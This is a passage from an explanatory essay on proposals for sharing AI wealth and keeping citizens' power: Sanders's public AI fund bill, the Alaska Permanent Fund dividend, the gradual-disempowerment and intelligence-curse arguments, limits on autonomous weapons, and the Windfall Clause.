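**Later payments.** The bill would also tax later share issues, including shares for employees, although Sanders and the Congressional Research Service describe the transfer as a one-time event. Otherwise, a company could shrink the public's half by selling new shares to other people. But the tax would make raising money this way expensive for existing private owners. If a company worth $200 billion and half owned by the public sold $20 billion of new shares, it would be worth $220 billion, and the public would have to own $110 billion of that. The new investors would own $20 billion, leaving the original private owners with $90 billion, $10 billion less than before. AI companies that need outside money to build data centers would therefore have a strong reason to borrow it instead.

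The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the AI part would pay the tax. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. Google would have to separate its models and data centers from a search engine that depends on both. AT&T took about two years to break up in the 1980s, so 90 days looks unrealistic. Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI, because the bill bars companies in other businesses from owning an AI company.

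A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate four members from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That protection may not hold, since the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of similar agencies in 2025 while their lawsuits continued.

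**Votes and board seats.** The commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. With exactly half of the votes, it would lack a majority but would usually win, because other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. The public's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

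Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call. But employers decide whether to replace workers like the bookkeeper, and the public would have a vote only at companies that earn at least $200 million from AI. At other employers, the commission could affect jobs only by changing what AI companies build and sell.

**Payouts.** Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. The bill only authorizes this spending, so Congress would still have to vote for it, and nobody would have a legal right to a $1,000 check. Congress could spend some or all of the money on health care, education or housing instead of cash payments.

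**Sales and bailouts.** Under the bill, no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares. This appears to let the commission sell some by choice, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

### What would each person get?

Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. With about 342 million people in the United States, a 5% payout would give each person

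5% × $7 trillion / 342 million = about $1,020 a year

The other designs look like this at the same payout:

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of all companies the bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |
| 50% of all companies the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,020 |
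| Enough for $12,000 a year per adult | $65 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 per adult |

OpenAI's gift would therefore pay each American about the price of a sandwich each year. If every company covered by the bill gave 5%, the payment would still be a tenth of what Sanders proposes. Even his fund would replace less than 2% of the bookkeeper's old salary. To pay for the basic income, a fund would need to own assets worth roughly as much as all the companies listed in the United States.

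The payments would grow with the companies' value. If superintelligence made AI companies ten times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay about $10,200 per person, while the OpenAI stake would pay about $62. A small stake can therefore provide a small bonus or set a precedent, but even with that growth it wouldn't be a safety net.

### Where would the cash come from?

A fund can be worth $7 trillion and still have very little cash. Sanders expects the payouts to come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all losing money in June. Fortune (2026) dismissed the idea of stakes in companies with such large losses as "a bailout in a blazer," but reported that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter.

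That description is unfair to a fund that pays nothing for its shares, because the fund can't lose money it never put in. But finding the cash for dividends would still be a problem. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share, so to send $350 billion to the public, the AI companies would also have to send $350 billion to their other owners. The total of $700 billion a year is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2024. For OpenAI, a 5% dividend would be $42.6 billion. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $25 billion in July, so it could not pay that much out of revenue even if it had no costs.

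Companies would also have less to invest if they paid such large dividends. At a more typical yield of about 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or $246 per person.

The commission could instead sell 5% of its shares each year. That would fund the full payment without any dividends, but the public's ownership and voting power would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Or Congress could postpone payouts until the companies were profitable, which would protect the fund but do nothing for people who lost their jobs in the meantime. A fund can't pay out 5% a year, keep all its shares and let unprofitable companies reinvest everything they earn.

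### Would the money arrive when people needed it?

AI shares fell sharply in late 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

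If Sanders's fund had been worth $7 trillion in September and fallen as much as the chip index, it would have dropped to $5.25 trillion. The bill bases each payment on the fund's average month-end value over the fiscal year, which begins in October. If shares stayed at the lower level, the payment would fall from about $1,020 to $780. Averaging over five years, as Alaska does, would give about $970 in the first year, though payments would keep shrinking if shares didn't recover.

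The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the 19th-century canal and railway manias and the dot-com bubble, all of which ended in crashes. It notes that disappointing returns on AI could increase the risk of a recession. People might then lose their jobs and part of their AI dividend at the same time.

Volatility would matter less if the fund rose whenever AI took people's jobs. Whether it did would depend on who kept the profits:

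| What happens | Workers | Fund of AI shares | Fund of all American shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers, and a few AI companies dominate | Lose wages | Gains a lot | Gains |
| AI replaces many workers, but competition keeps AI cheap | Lose wages | Gains little | Gains if companies using AI keep the savings |
| AI disappoints, and its shares crash | Some lose jobs in a recession | Loses a lot | Loses less |

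Cheap AI is a serious possibility, given OpenAI's price cuts and the strength of open-weight models. If prices keep falling, the money saved on the bookkeeper's salary may go to her old employer as profit rather than to an AI company. A fund that owned shares in every industry would then do better than one that owned only AI companies.

But a broad fund would have little influence over any one company. Norway's oil fund, the largest of its kind, generally may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, which spreads its risk and keeps it from running businesses. Sanders wants his fund to be able to stop companies from doing harm, so it would need large stakes in a few of them. The Norwegian approach is better for a safety net. Safety rules for every company would also prevent harm more directly than owning shares in some of them.

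### Can a government regulate a company it owns?

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts the company's products. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that a stake could complicate regulation and increase the pressure for a federal bailout. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, or $85 billion, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion and pay each person 62 cents less a year. With a 50% stake, the annual payment would fall by about $6. Neither amount is a good reason for voters to accept a dangerous model. The government also has a financial interest in every profitable company already, through taxes.

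The bigger worry is that officials might do favors for a company that had given them something to announce. While OpenAI was discussing its gift, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios. Altman had suggested that a stake could improve relations between the industry and its regulators, TechSpot reported. If regulators treated OpenAI better because of the gift, each member of the public would be getting $6 a year in return for weaker oversight. Taking the same percentage from every developer would prevent favoritism toward one of them, but regulators could still be lenient with the whole industry.

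David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, fears that direct ownership would give the government too much control. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that the United States could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style "social credit system." The warning is extreme, but it applies more to voting shares than to non-voting ones, which would pay the same dividends and leave regulation to agencies that have to follow published rules. Sanders would not accept non-voting shares, because he wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no."

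### Effects on competition and investment

The American Action Forum argues that companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to win government contracts. Customers and suppliers might then care more about a company's relationship with the White House than about its products.

This danger seems greater for a voluntary 5% stake than for Sanders's bill. A company could find it worthwhile to give up 5% to gain the government's favor, while losing half of the company would be a heavy burden that smaller rivals did not share. The bill's threshold creates a different problem. If a company worth $4 billion raised its AI revenue from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $2 billion. Many would stop growing or split the business in two, although the bill counts companies under common control as one. A rate that started at a few percent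 and rose with revenue would avoid the sudden loss.

The think tank also objects that one owner would have directors at competing companies. It calls such common ownership generally illegal. This overstates the law, because index-fund managers legally own large stakes in most big rivals, but federal antitrust law does restrict the same person from sitting on competitors' boards. The bill tries to address this by forbidding the commission to coordinate how companies compete, but the Forum doubts anyone could enforce that when all the public's directors have the same goals.

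If courts did enforce the ban, they could defeat one of the bill's purposes. Suppose the commission thinks a new kind of model is too dangerous to release. Making only OpenAI delay it would send customers to Anthropic, and making both companies delay would arguably coordinate competitors. An ordinary safety law could bind both without this problem.

A surprise tax on existing shares could discourage future investment, though it would not undo investments people had already made. Investors in biotechnology or fusion power might expect Congress to take half of their companies too once those companies succeeded. Altman's 2.5% yearly levy would be easier to plan for and would leave investors most of their gains for at least a decade.

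### Could Congress legally take half of a company?

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. It doesn't say on what grounds, but two are likely.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts don't normally treat taxes as takings, and Sanders has written his bill as a tax. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year. The bill's demand for half of a company's shares, with voting rights, looks a lot like that requirement.

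The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population. A state with 10% of the population would have to pay 10% of the total, which is impossible for a tax on companies concentrated in California. Sanders calls his proposal an excise tax on AI business activity because excises are exempt from this rule. Opponents would reply that it is really a direct tax on owning a company.

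It is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule, so relying on a fund that needs the full 50% would be risky. Congress could weaken the takings argument by letting companies pay in cash or shares, and by charging a few percent a year instead of half at once. A voluntary gift avoids both arguments, although Quartz (2026) reported that nobody had worked out how a company could legally transfer the shares. OpenAI's other investors might also object to giving away part of what they own.

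### From OpenAI to Nvidia

President Trump has been taking stakes in companies without a law like Sanders's. By December 1, 2026, the government owned part of 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Axios reported that the government often got the shares in exchange for federal money that Congress had meant to provide without taking ownership.

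Newly unsealed court documents suggest that at least one of these deals, in which Intel gave the government a 9.9% stake in 2025, was hardly voluntary. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that papers prepared for Intel's board described a government lawyer warning the company not to think "that this is a negotiation," and advised that "rejection will have consequences." These are Intel's own documents, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed. They are still a good argument for setting any public stake by law, with the same terms for every company, because a company that depends on the government for permits and contracts can't easily refuse a private request.

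The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details of its plans for AI companies as of July. Outlook Business reports that Altman had discussed OpenAI's proposal with the president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

By December, the White House was also considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Senior officials said people should take Trump's comments about it seriously, according to Primack. Trump had not yet taken the proposal to the company, and the White House had not announced a size, price or date, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Charles's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported that Bessent warned against the idea.

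Unlike a gift of OpenAI shares, Nvidia shares bought by the government would have to be paid for. If the government borrowed $40 billion at 4% to buy them at the market price, it would owe $1.6 billion a year in interest. The public would come out ahead only if the shares returned more than 4%, and it would bear the loss if they fell as chip shares did that autumn. Americans would be richer from the start only if Nvidia sold the shares for less than they were worth, and its other shareholders, including ordinary people's pension funds, would pay for the discount.

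## Would access and payments keep power in citizens' hands?

OpenAI's case for wide access is political as well as economic. The company wants AI to give people influence and would consider it a failure if a few people ended up controlling the technology. In its paper for G20 ministers, it warned that incumbents' advantages could "deepen and compound" if only the largest institutions could afford the most capable agents. It also worried that some workers would direct agents while agents managed the other workers.

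Access would give people some of this influence. The bookkeeper could have AI read a long zoning plan, find the part that affects her street and draft an objection for the city council. But the council could use AI to answer every objection politely and leave the plan unchanged. Her objection matters only if the council has a reason to care what she thinks. Today it does, because she votes, pays local taxes and belongs to the workforce that local employers depend on. Superintelligence could remove most of those reasons, and then neither a subscription nor a monthly check would give her much power.

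### How people could lose their leverage

Two works from 2025 develop this worry in detail. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on the incentives of governments and companies. Together, they make an argument with four steps:

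1. Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Superintelligent AI, combined with good robots, could do the work, generate the tax revenue and replace soldiers and officials.
3. Governments and companies would then lose little by ignoring people.
4. People would depend on benefits that the government could withdraw.

Plenty of history supports the claim that people have leverage over those who need them. Governments that wanted productive taxpayers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Technology companies offer engineers high salaries and free meals because the engineers could work elsewhere. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

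Retired people have political influence even though most of them no longer work. American politicians are wary of cutting their pensions because they vote in large numbers. If votes alone can protect retirees, they might protect everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections matter but think governments' dependence on citizens may matter even more. The example of retirees can't show which matters more, because they live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who would object if a government canceled elections. No country has yet held elections in which hardly anyone's work mattered.

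Drago and Laine argue that companies could do without ordinary customers by selling to one another, to governments and to wealthy owners, who might want data centers, power plants or a colony on Mars. A basic income would help citizens keep some power, because people with money to spend would still influence what companies made. Their influence would shrink if their payments grew more slowly than the rest of the economy.

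The payments could also shift power toward the government. Today the government depends on taxes from people like the bookkeeper. If it taxed AI companies instead and sent her $1,000 a month, she would need the government much more than it needed her. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. An official could, for example, threaten to stop the payments of people who joined a protest. Such threats would be harder to carry out quietly if the government paid everyone automatically than if officials decided each application.

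A safety net could therefore prevent poverty without preserving people's power. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable, and may be richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state uses its power. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even as the economy grows, and a basic income fixed in dollars would buy less each year.

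It is hard to say how likely any of this is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a big assumption, because people who still have votes and jobs could interrupt the process. Responding to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder.

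### What oil states can and can't tell us

Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries whose governments get much of their money from a resource rather than from taxing people's work. Their citizens are often poorer and less free than the country's wealth would suggest, because the rulers can sell oil or minerals without educating or consulting most of the population. Drago and Laine expect superintelligence to create the same temptation to neglect citizens everywhere, with taxes on AI profits replacing oil revenue.

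They suggest watching where governments get their money:

| Government | Source of revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal), 2025 | Corporate income tax | About 9% |
| Average OECD country, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Mining | About a third |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |
| State of Alaska (general-purpose budget) | Permanent Fund and oil | About 90% |

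The United States is still far from being a rentier state, one that relies on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens. Corporate tax's share of federal revenue would have to more than triple to match oil's share of government revenue in Norway.

Dependence on a resource doesn't determine how a government treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, early childhood deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

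Fear of revolt can therefore make a ruler generous even when he doesn't need people's taxes. But AI could weaken this leverage too. A government that could read everyone's messages and send autonomous drones against a crowd would have less to fear from an uprising. Drago and Laine also doubt that generosity based on fear would last, because a regime could return to repression once the danger passed.

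Norway is the most encouraging example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the public has clearly benefited. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a free press before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

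This is good news for established democracies, but Norway's government still depends on its citizens, and a government with superintelligent AI might not. About 70% of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and spending, and the state needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and defend the country. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but we can't tell from its example whether one would keep doing so if it no longer needed its citizens.

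### Alaska's dividend since 2016

Alaska is a better test in one respect because its government hardly depends on taxing residents. It has no personal income tax or state sales tax. According to the Juneau Independent, more than 60% of its general-purpose budget comes from the Permanent Fund and roughly 30% from oil.

Justice Winfree recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that Alaskans voted to create the fund in 1976. The constitutional amendment they approved puts at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the fund and forbids the state from spending the principal. Lawmakers added the yearly dividend later, by ordinary legislation. Their formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that among eligible residents, which is roughly half of an average year's income.

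The state followed the formula for more than three decades. In 2016, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. Walker said he had to reduce the payment to preserve future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend should be paid automatically. In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the constitution protects the fund's principal but that the legislature has to approve spending from its income each year, and the governor can veto that spending. A critic of the ruling complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a law requiring the payments.

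That is roughly what happened in Alaska. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers have abandoned the formula, which they widely consider unaffordable, and now negotiate the amount with the rest of the budget. In the 2026 negotiations, the governor proposed following the formula and paying about $3,650, which would have left a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, according to the Juneau Independent. Residents received $1,200, including $200 toward energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

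A family of four therefore received $9,800 less than it would have under the formula. A poor family lost as much as a rich one, whereas an income tax could have raised the money mainly from people who could afford it.

Walker has since campaigned for governor on a plan to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. This would equal about eight years of dividends at the 2026 amount, but less than three years' worth under the formula. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley (2026) argues in *The Friday column: The fiscal amendment* that the amendment should also protect the dividend, because otherwise it would secure money for the government but not for families.

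Alaska only partly supports the pessimistic argument. For more than 40 years, its residents have received public services and a dividend from a government that barely taxes them, which suggests that voters can secure a lot even when the government doesn't depend on their taxes. Politicians reduced the dividend largely to pay for services for the same residents, rather than to enrich themselves. But Alaskans also have federal courts to protect their rights and can move to another state. People in a country run with superintelligence might have no outside authority to turn to and no better place to go.

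### Could the law make benefits permanent?

Alaska's experience suggests putting guarantees in a constitution. The state's constitution has kept politicians from spending the Permanent Fund's principal as they like, but an ordinary law failed to protect the dividend.

A basic income created by an act of Congress would be no safer than Social Security payments, which Congress can reduce by passing a law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that workers don't have a property right to future Social Security payments, even though they have paid Social Security taxes.

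Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions might require governments to meet people's basic needs. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. A guarantee would therefore be very hard to obtain and just as hard to repeal.

How easily courts could enforce a guarantee would depend heavily on its wording. Courts can enforce Alaska's ban on spending the principal of its Permanent Fund by blocking the withdrawal. To enforce a duty to meet basic needs, judges would have to decide how much people need and order the legislature to spend it. A precise rule, such as one requiring the government to divide a fixed percentage of its revenue equally among all citizens, would be easier to enforce. Even then, the guarantee would work only as long as officials obeyed the courts.

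### Would owning shares give people power?

Sanders's plan for public voting shares is a good answer to part of the problem, because shareholders can vote whether or not they work. Someone who has been unemployed for ten years has the same vote per share as someone with a job.

But under his bill, a federal commission would cast the votes, so citizens would have this power only as long as the government represented them. If a president took control of the commission, the shares would add influence over the AI companies to the president's existing power. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that using the state to control the economy makes people more dependent on the state remaining democratic.

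Capital accounts would spread ownership more widely. They would also be harder to take back than yearly payments, because the government generally has to compensate people for property it takes but can reduce a payment through the budget. If people could vote their own shares, no single official would control all the votes. But many people would probably leave voting to a fund manager, and some would sell their shares to pay bills if the law allowed it.

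Ownership may not preserve power forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. A fund that held only today's AI companies could similarly lose influence if newer companies overtook them. To avoid this, it would need to keep acquiring shares in new companies, as it would under Altman's yearly levy.

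### Could a personal AI represent its user?

An AI that worked only for its user could help people deal with a government or economy too complicated for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would faithfully argue for a person's interests and keep up with faster systems. The bookkeeper's delegate could read every bill before Congress, flag the ones that might affect her benefits, and tell her representative in detail what she wanted.

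A delegate would have to put its user ahead of the company that made it, like the assistants Aguirre proposes, and keep up with the delegates of richer people, so access to a chatbot would not be enough. Open-weight models would help with loyalty, since a user or an independent organization could run the delegate. But even a loyal and capable delegate would mostly let the bookkeeper make her views heard, and a government that didn't need her support could decline to act on them.

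Drago and Laine hope that personal agents could give people economic power too. Each agent would use its user's judgment and local knowledge to earn money, and the user would pay tax on that income. Governments would then have a reason to help people prosper again. Drago and Laine also propose banning AI systems from owning property or shares and from running companies, so that humans would legally own whatever their agents earned.

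This plan works best while people still know something their agents don't. A bookkeeper who had worked with local restaurants for 20 years might know which owners paid their suppliers late. Once a superintelligence could learn that from the restaurants' accounts, it would gain little from her knowledge. She might still collect her agent's earnings, but that income would depend on the law rather than on anything she contributed. It would also be far smaller than the income of someone who could afford to run 10,000 agents.

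### Limits on governments and companies

Another approach is to stop governments from becoming too powerful to resist. Anthropic's Amodei proposes four measures. One is the right to AI as capable as the government's in a dispute with it. The others are:

- **Control over autonomous weapons.** The weapons, and any AI that commands them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might have an off switch.
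- **A ban on domestic use.** The military and police should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- **Limits on surveillance.** The government should not be able to avoid privacy protections by buying data that people have given to companies and having AI analyze it in bulk.

These measures address the loss of leverage more directly than cash or subscriptions do. A government that wanted to put down a protest would still need human police officers, and some might refuse. Amodei makes the same point about soldiers, who are more likely than machines to object to an illegal order.

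Amodei would allow autonomous weapons for defense against foreign enemies, so the government would still own them, and a leader willing to ignore elections might also ignore the ban. An off switch controlled by judges would be a stronger safeguard because the leader would have to disable it before using the weapons. Governments would also feel pressure to remove human checks if rivals did so first, especially in a war. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly temporary unless countries agree on them.

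Amodei also worries about companies, citing the East India Company, which ruled large parts of India. He writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." Besides regulation, he wants AI companies to have unusually strong internal checks. His example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold his own company, Anthropic, to its mission. Such bodies may help, but a company that designs its own check has an interest in keeping it weak, so the public also needs legal protections.

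### Which protections have to come first?

Most of these protections need new laws, and citizens can best demand those laws while governments and employers still depend on citizens. Alaska created its fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Voters were protecting money that nobody had received yet, so there was less conflict over it.

The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance are the most urgent. Once a government has an army that will obey any order, the public may have no way to make the government accept a court's off switch. Supporters of a constitutional guarantee would also need to start early, because they would have to win over Congress and 38 states while politicians still feared losing votes. Laws on who can own AI and its earnings would be easier to pass before AI companies have much more money to spend on lobbying.

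Personal delegates can wait longer because developers can improve them at any time, although the law would need to settle early whom they must serve. Cash benefits can also start later, as Anthropic proposes, but postponing the largest programs until unemployment exceeds historical peaks is risky. Mass unemployment can produce strong demands for help, as it did in the 1930s, but employers and governments then expected to need the unemployed again. If AI made most workers permanently unnecessary, they might have little power to obtain help when they needed it most.

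There may be less time than Drago and Laine expected. In April 2025, they cited research from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would have taken almost seven more years to complete month-long software tasks reliably. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would cut the wait roughly in half. Software tasks are a poor guide to when robots could replace police officers or soldiers, so people would probably keep some kinds of leverage for longer. Drago and Laine advise slowing the replacement of workers by building tools that people direct instead of agents that work alone. Even a delay of only a few years would be useful, since a single constitutional amendment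 could take that long.

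## What would people outside the leading AI countries receive?

The detailed plans offer very little to most of the world's people, who, unlike Americans, can't vote for the government that taxes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sanders's fund would pay people in the United States. Anthropic says the principles behind its framework are meant to be global, but its capital accounts are for "every American." OpenAI wants everyone to have access to AI agents, but it asks governments to provide that access.

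Suppose a woman in Senegal earns $300 a month answering customers' emails for a French phone company. She has no savings, and no frontier AI company is based in her country. If an American AI system takes over her work, Senegal loses the tax on her wages. France can tax the phone company's higher profits, and the United States can tax the AI company's. Senegal could tax AI that people buy in Senegal, but the buyer here is in France.

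People outside the leading AI countries may have no safety net to expand. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to an International Labour Organization figure that Anthropic cites, which leaves about four billion people without it. The 52% includes people who receive only a pension or child benefit. Only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives an unemployment benefit. The organization estimates that basic social protection, including health care, would cost low- and middle-income countries about $1.4 trillion a year more than they now spend.

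Anthropic advises countries to build the systems for identifying and paying people before they need them. Poor countries can do this quickly, though finding the money is harder. In 2020, Togo used mobile phones to send emergency cash to hundreds of thousands of informal workers within weeks.

AI may take longer to affect poor countries, where fewer people do office work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* cites research by Arul Murugan and colleagues that found lower exposure to AI in developing countries, but higher exposure where families depend on money from relatives abroad. If the woman's brother sends her part of his salary from an office job in Paris, she could lose that income too. A UN panel warned in July that the uneven spread of AI could worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

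### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract that AI companies would sign before they became extremely profitable. Each company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of everything the world produces. The rates rise in brackets, as with an income tax, and each applies only to the profits inside its bracket. With world output at about $120 trillion, the illustrative rates would work like this:

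| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in dollars | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe

1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.2 trillion = about $251 billion a year

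or roughly 10% of its profits. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that is $30 each, a tenth of what the woman in Senegal used to earn in a month. If the company's profits reached 10% of world output, each person would get about $260.

The money would cover more of the need if it went only to the poorest countries. The International Labour Organization estimates that basic protection in low-income countries would cost about $308 billion a year above current spending, and $251 billion would cover four-fifths of that. But the woman would get nothing under this approach, because the World Bank classes Senegal as a lower-middle-income country.

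O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money by person, by country or by need. Dividing the $251 billion equally among the 193 members of the United Nations would give Senegal about $68 per person and Liechtenstein more than $30,000.

The brackets would also raise much more if one company captured most of the profits. A single company earning 4.5% of world output would owe about $851 billion. Five companies earning 0.9% each would owe $48 billion in total, although their combined profits would be the same. Applying the brackets to the whole industry's profits would avoid this, but companies would then have to agree on how to divide the payment.

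No company is close to a windfall yet. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach even the 1% bracket. Alphabet, which made more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, would probably be in that bracket now and owe a few hundred million dollars. An AI company that is losing money would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early costs a company little and could bring it goodwill, help it recruit, and make governments less likely to seize its profits later. They give the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If that happened, the company would owe $488 billion a year. With future costs discounted at 10% a year, its expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million.

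That argument has weakened as AI has improved. If the same profits were ten years away and 10% likely, the calculation would give an expected cost of about $170 billion. The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the most reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

A signed contract could block several obvious ways for a company to escape its promise. It could cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving profits between them wouldn't help. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit. Small payments in the 1% bracket would give the company practice in paying and make it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

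All of this depends on companies signing a windfall clause. In the online discussion of *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, one participant knew of no company that had signed one and set up a legally binding trust, and expected chief executives to have much freedom in designing any trust. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add that companies need to believe the commitments are credible because they are competing.

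OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. O'Keefe and colleagues cited its "capped-profit" structure as a precedent because it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, though its nonprofit parent received about a quarter of the company's shares. The nonprofit may still do a lot of good with those shares, but the cap was a weak guarantee because the company could renegotiate it.

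Even when a company offers to share its profits, the public may not receive them. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large sum for social welfare, but the governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

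A tax would be easier to enforce than a Windfall Clause, but governments spend tax revenue mainly on their own citizens, whereas a company can agree to send money anywhere. The United States could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to sign a Windfall Clause before releasing a frontier model, but American politicians would then have to explain to voters why the money was going abroad.

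### Buying into the companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom means it as an arrangement for the period before full superintelligence, and he notes that the world is already partway there, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. His model would go further in several ways:

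- Leading AI companies would sell shares widely, including to citizens and governments of rival countries, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.
- The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.
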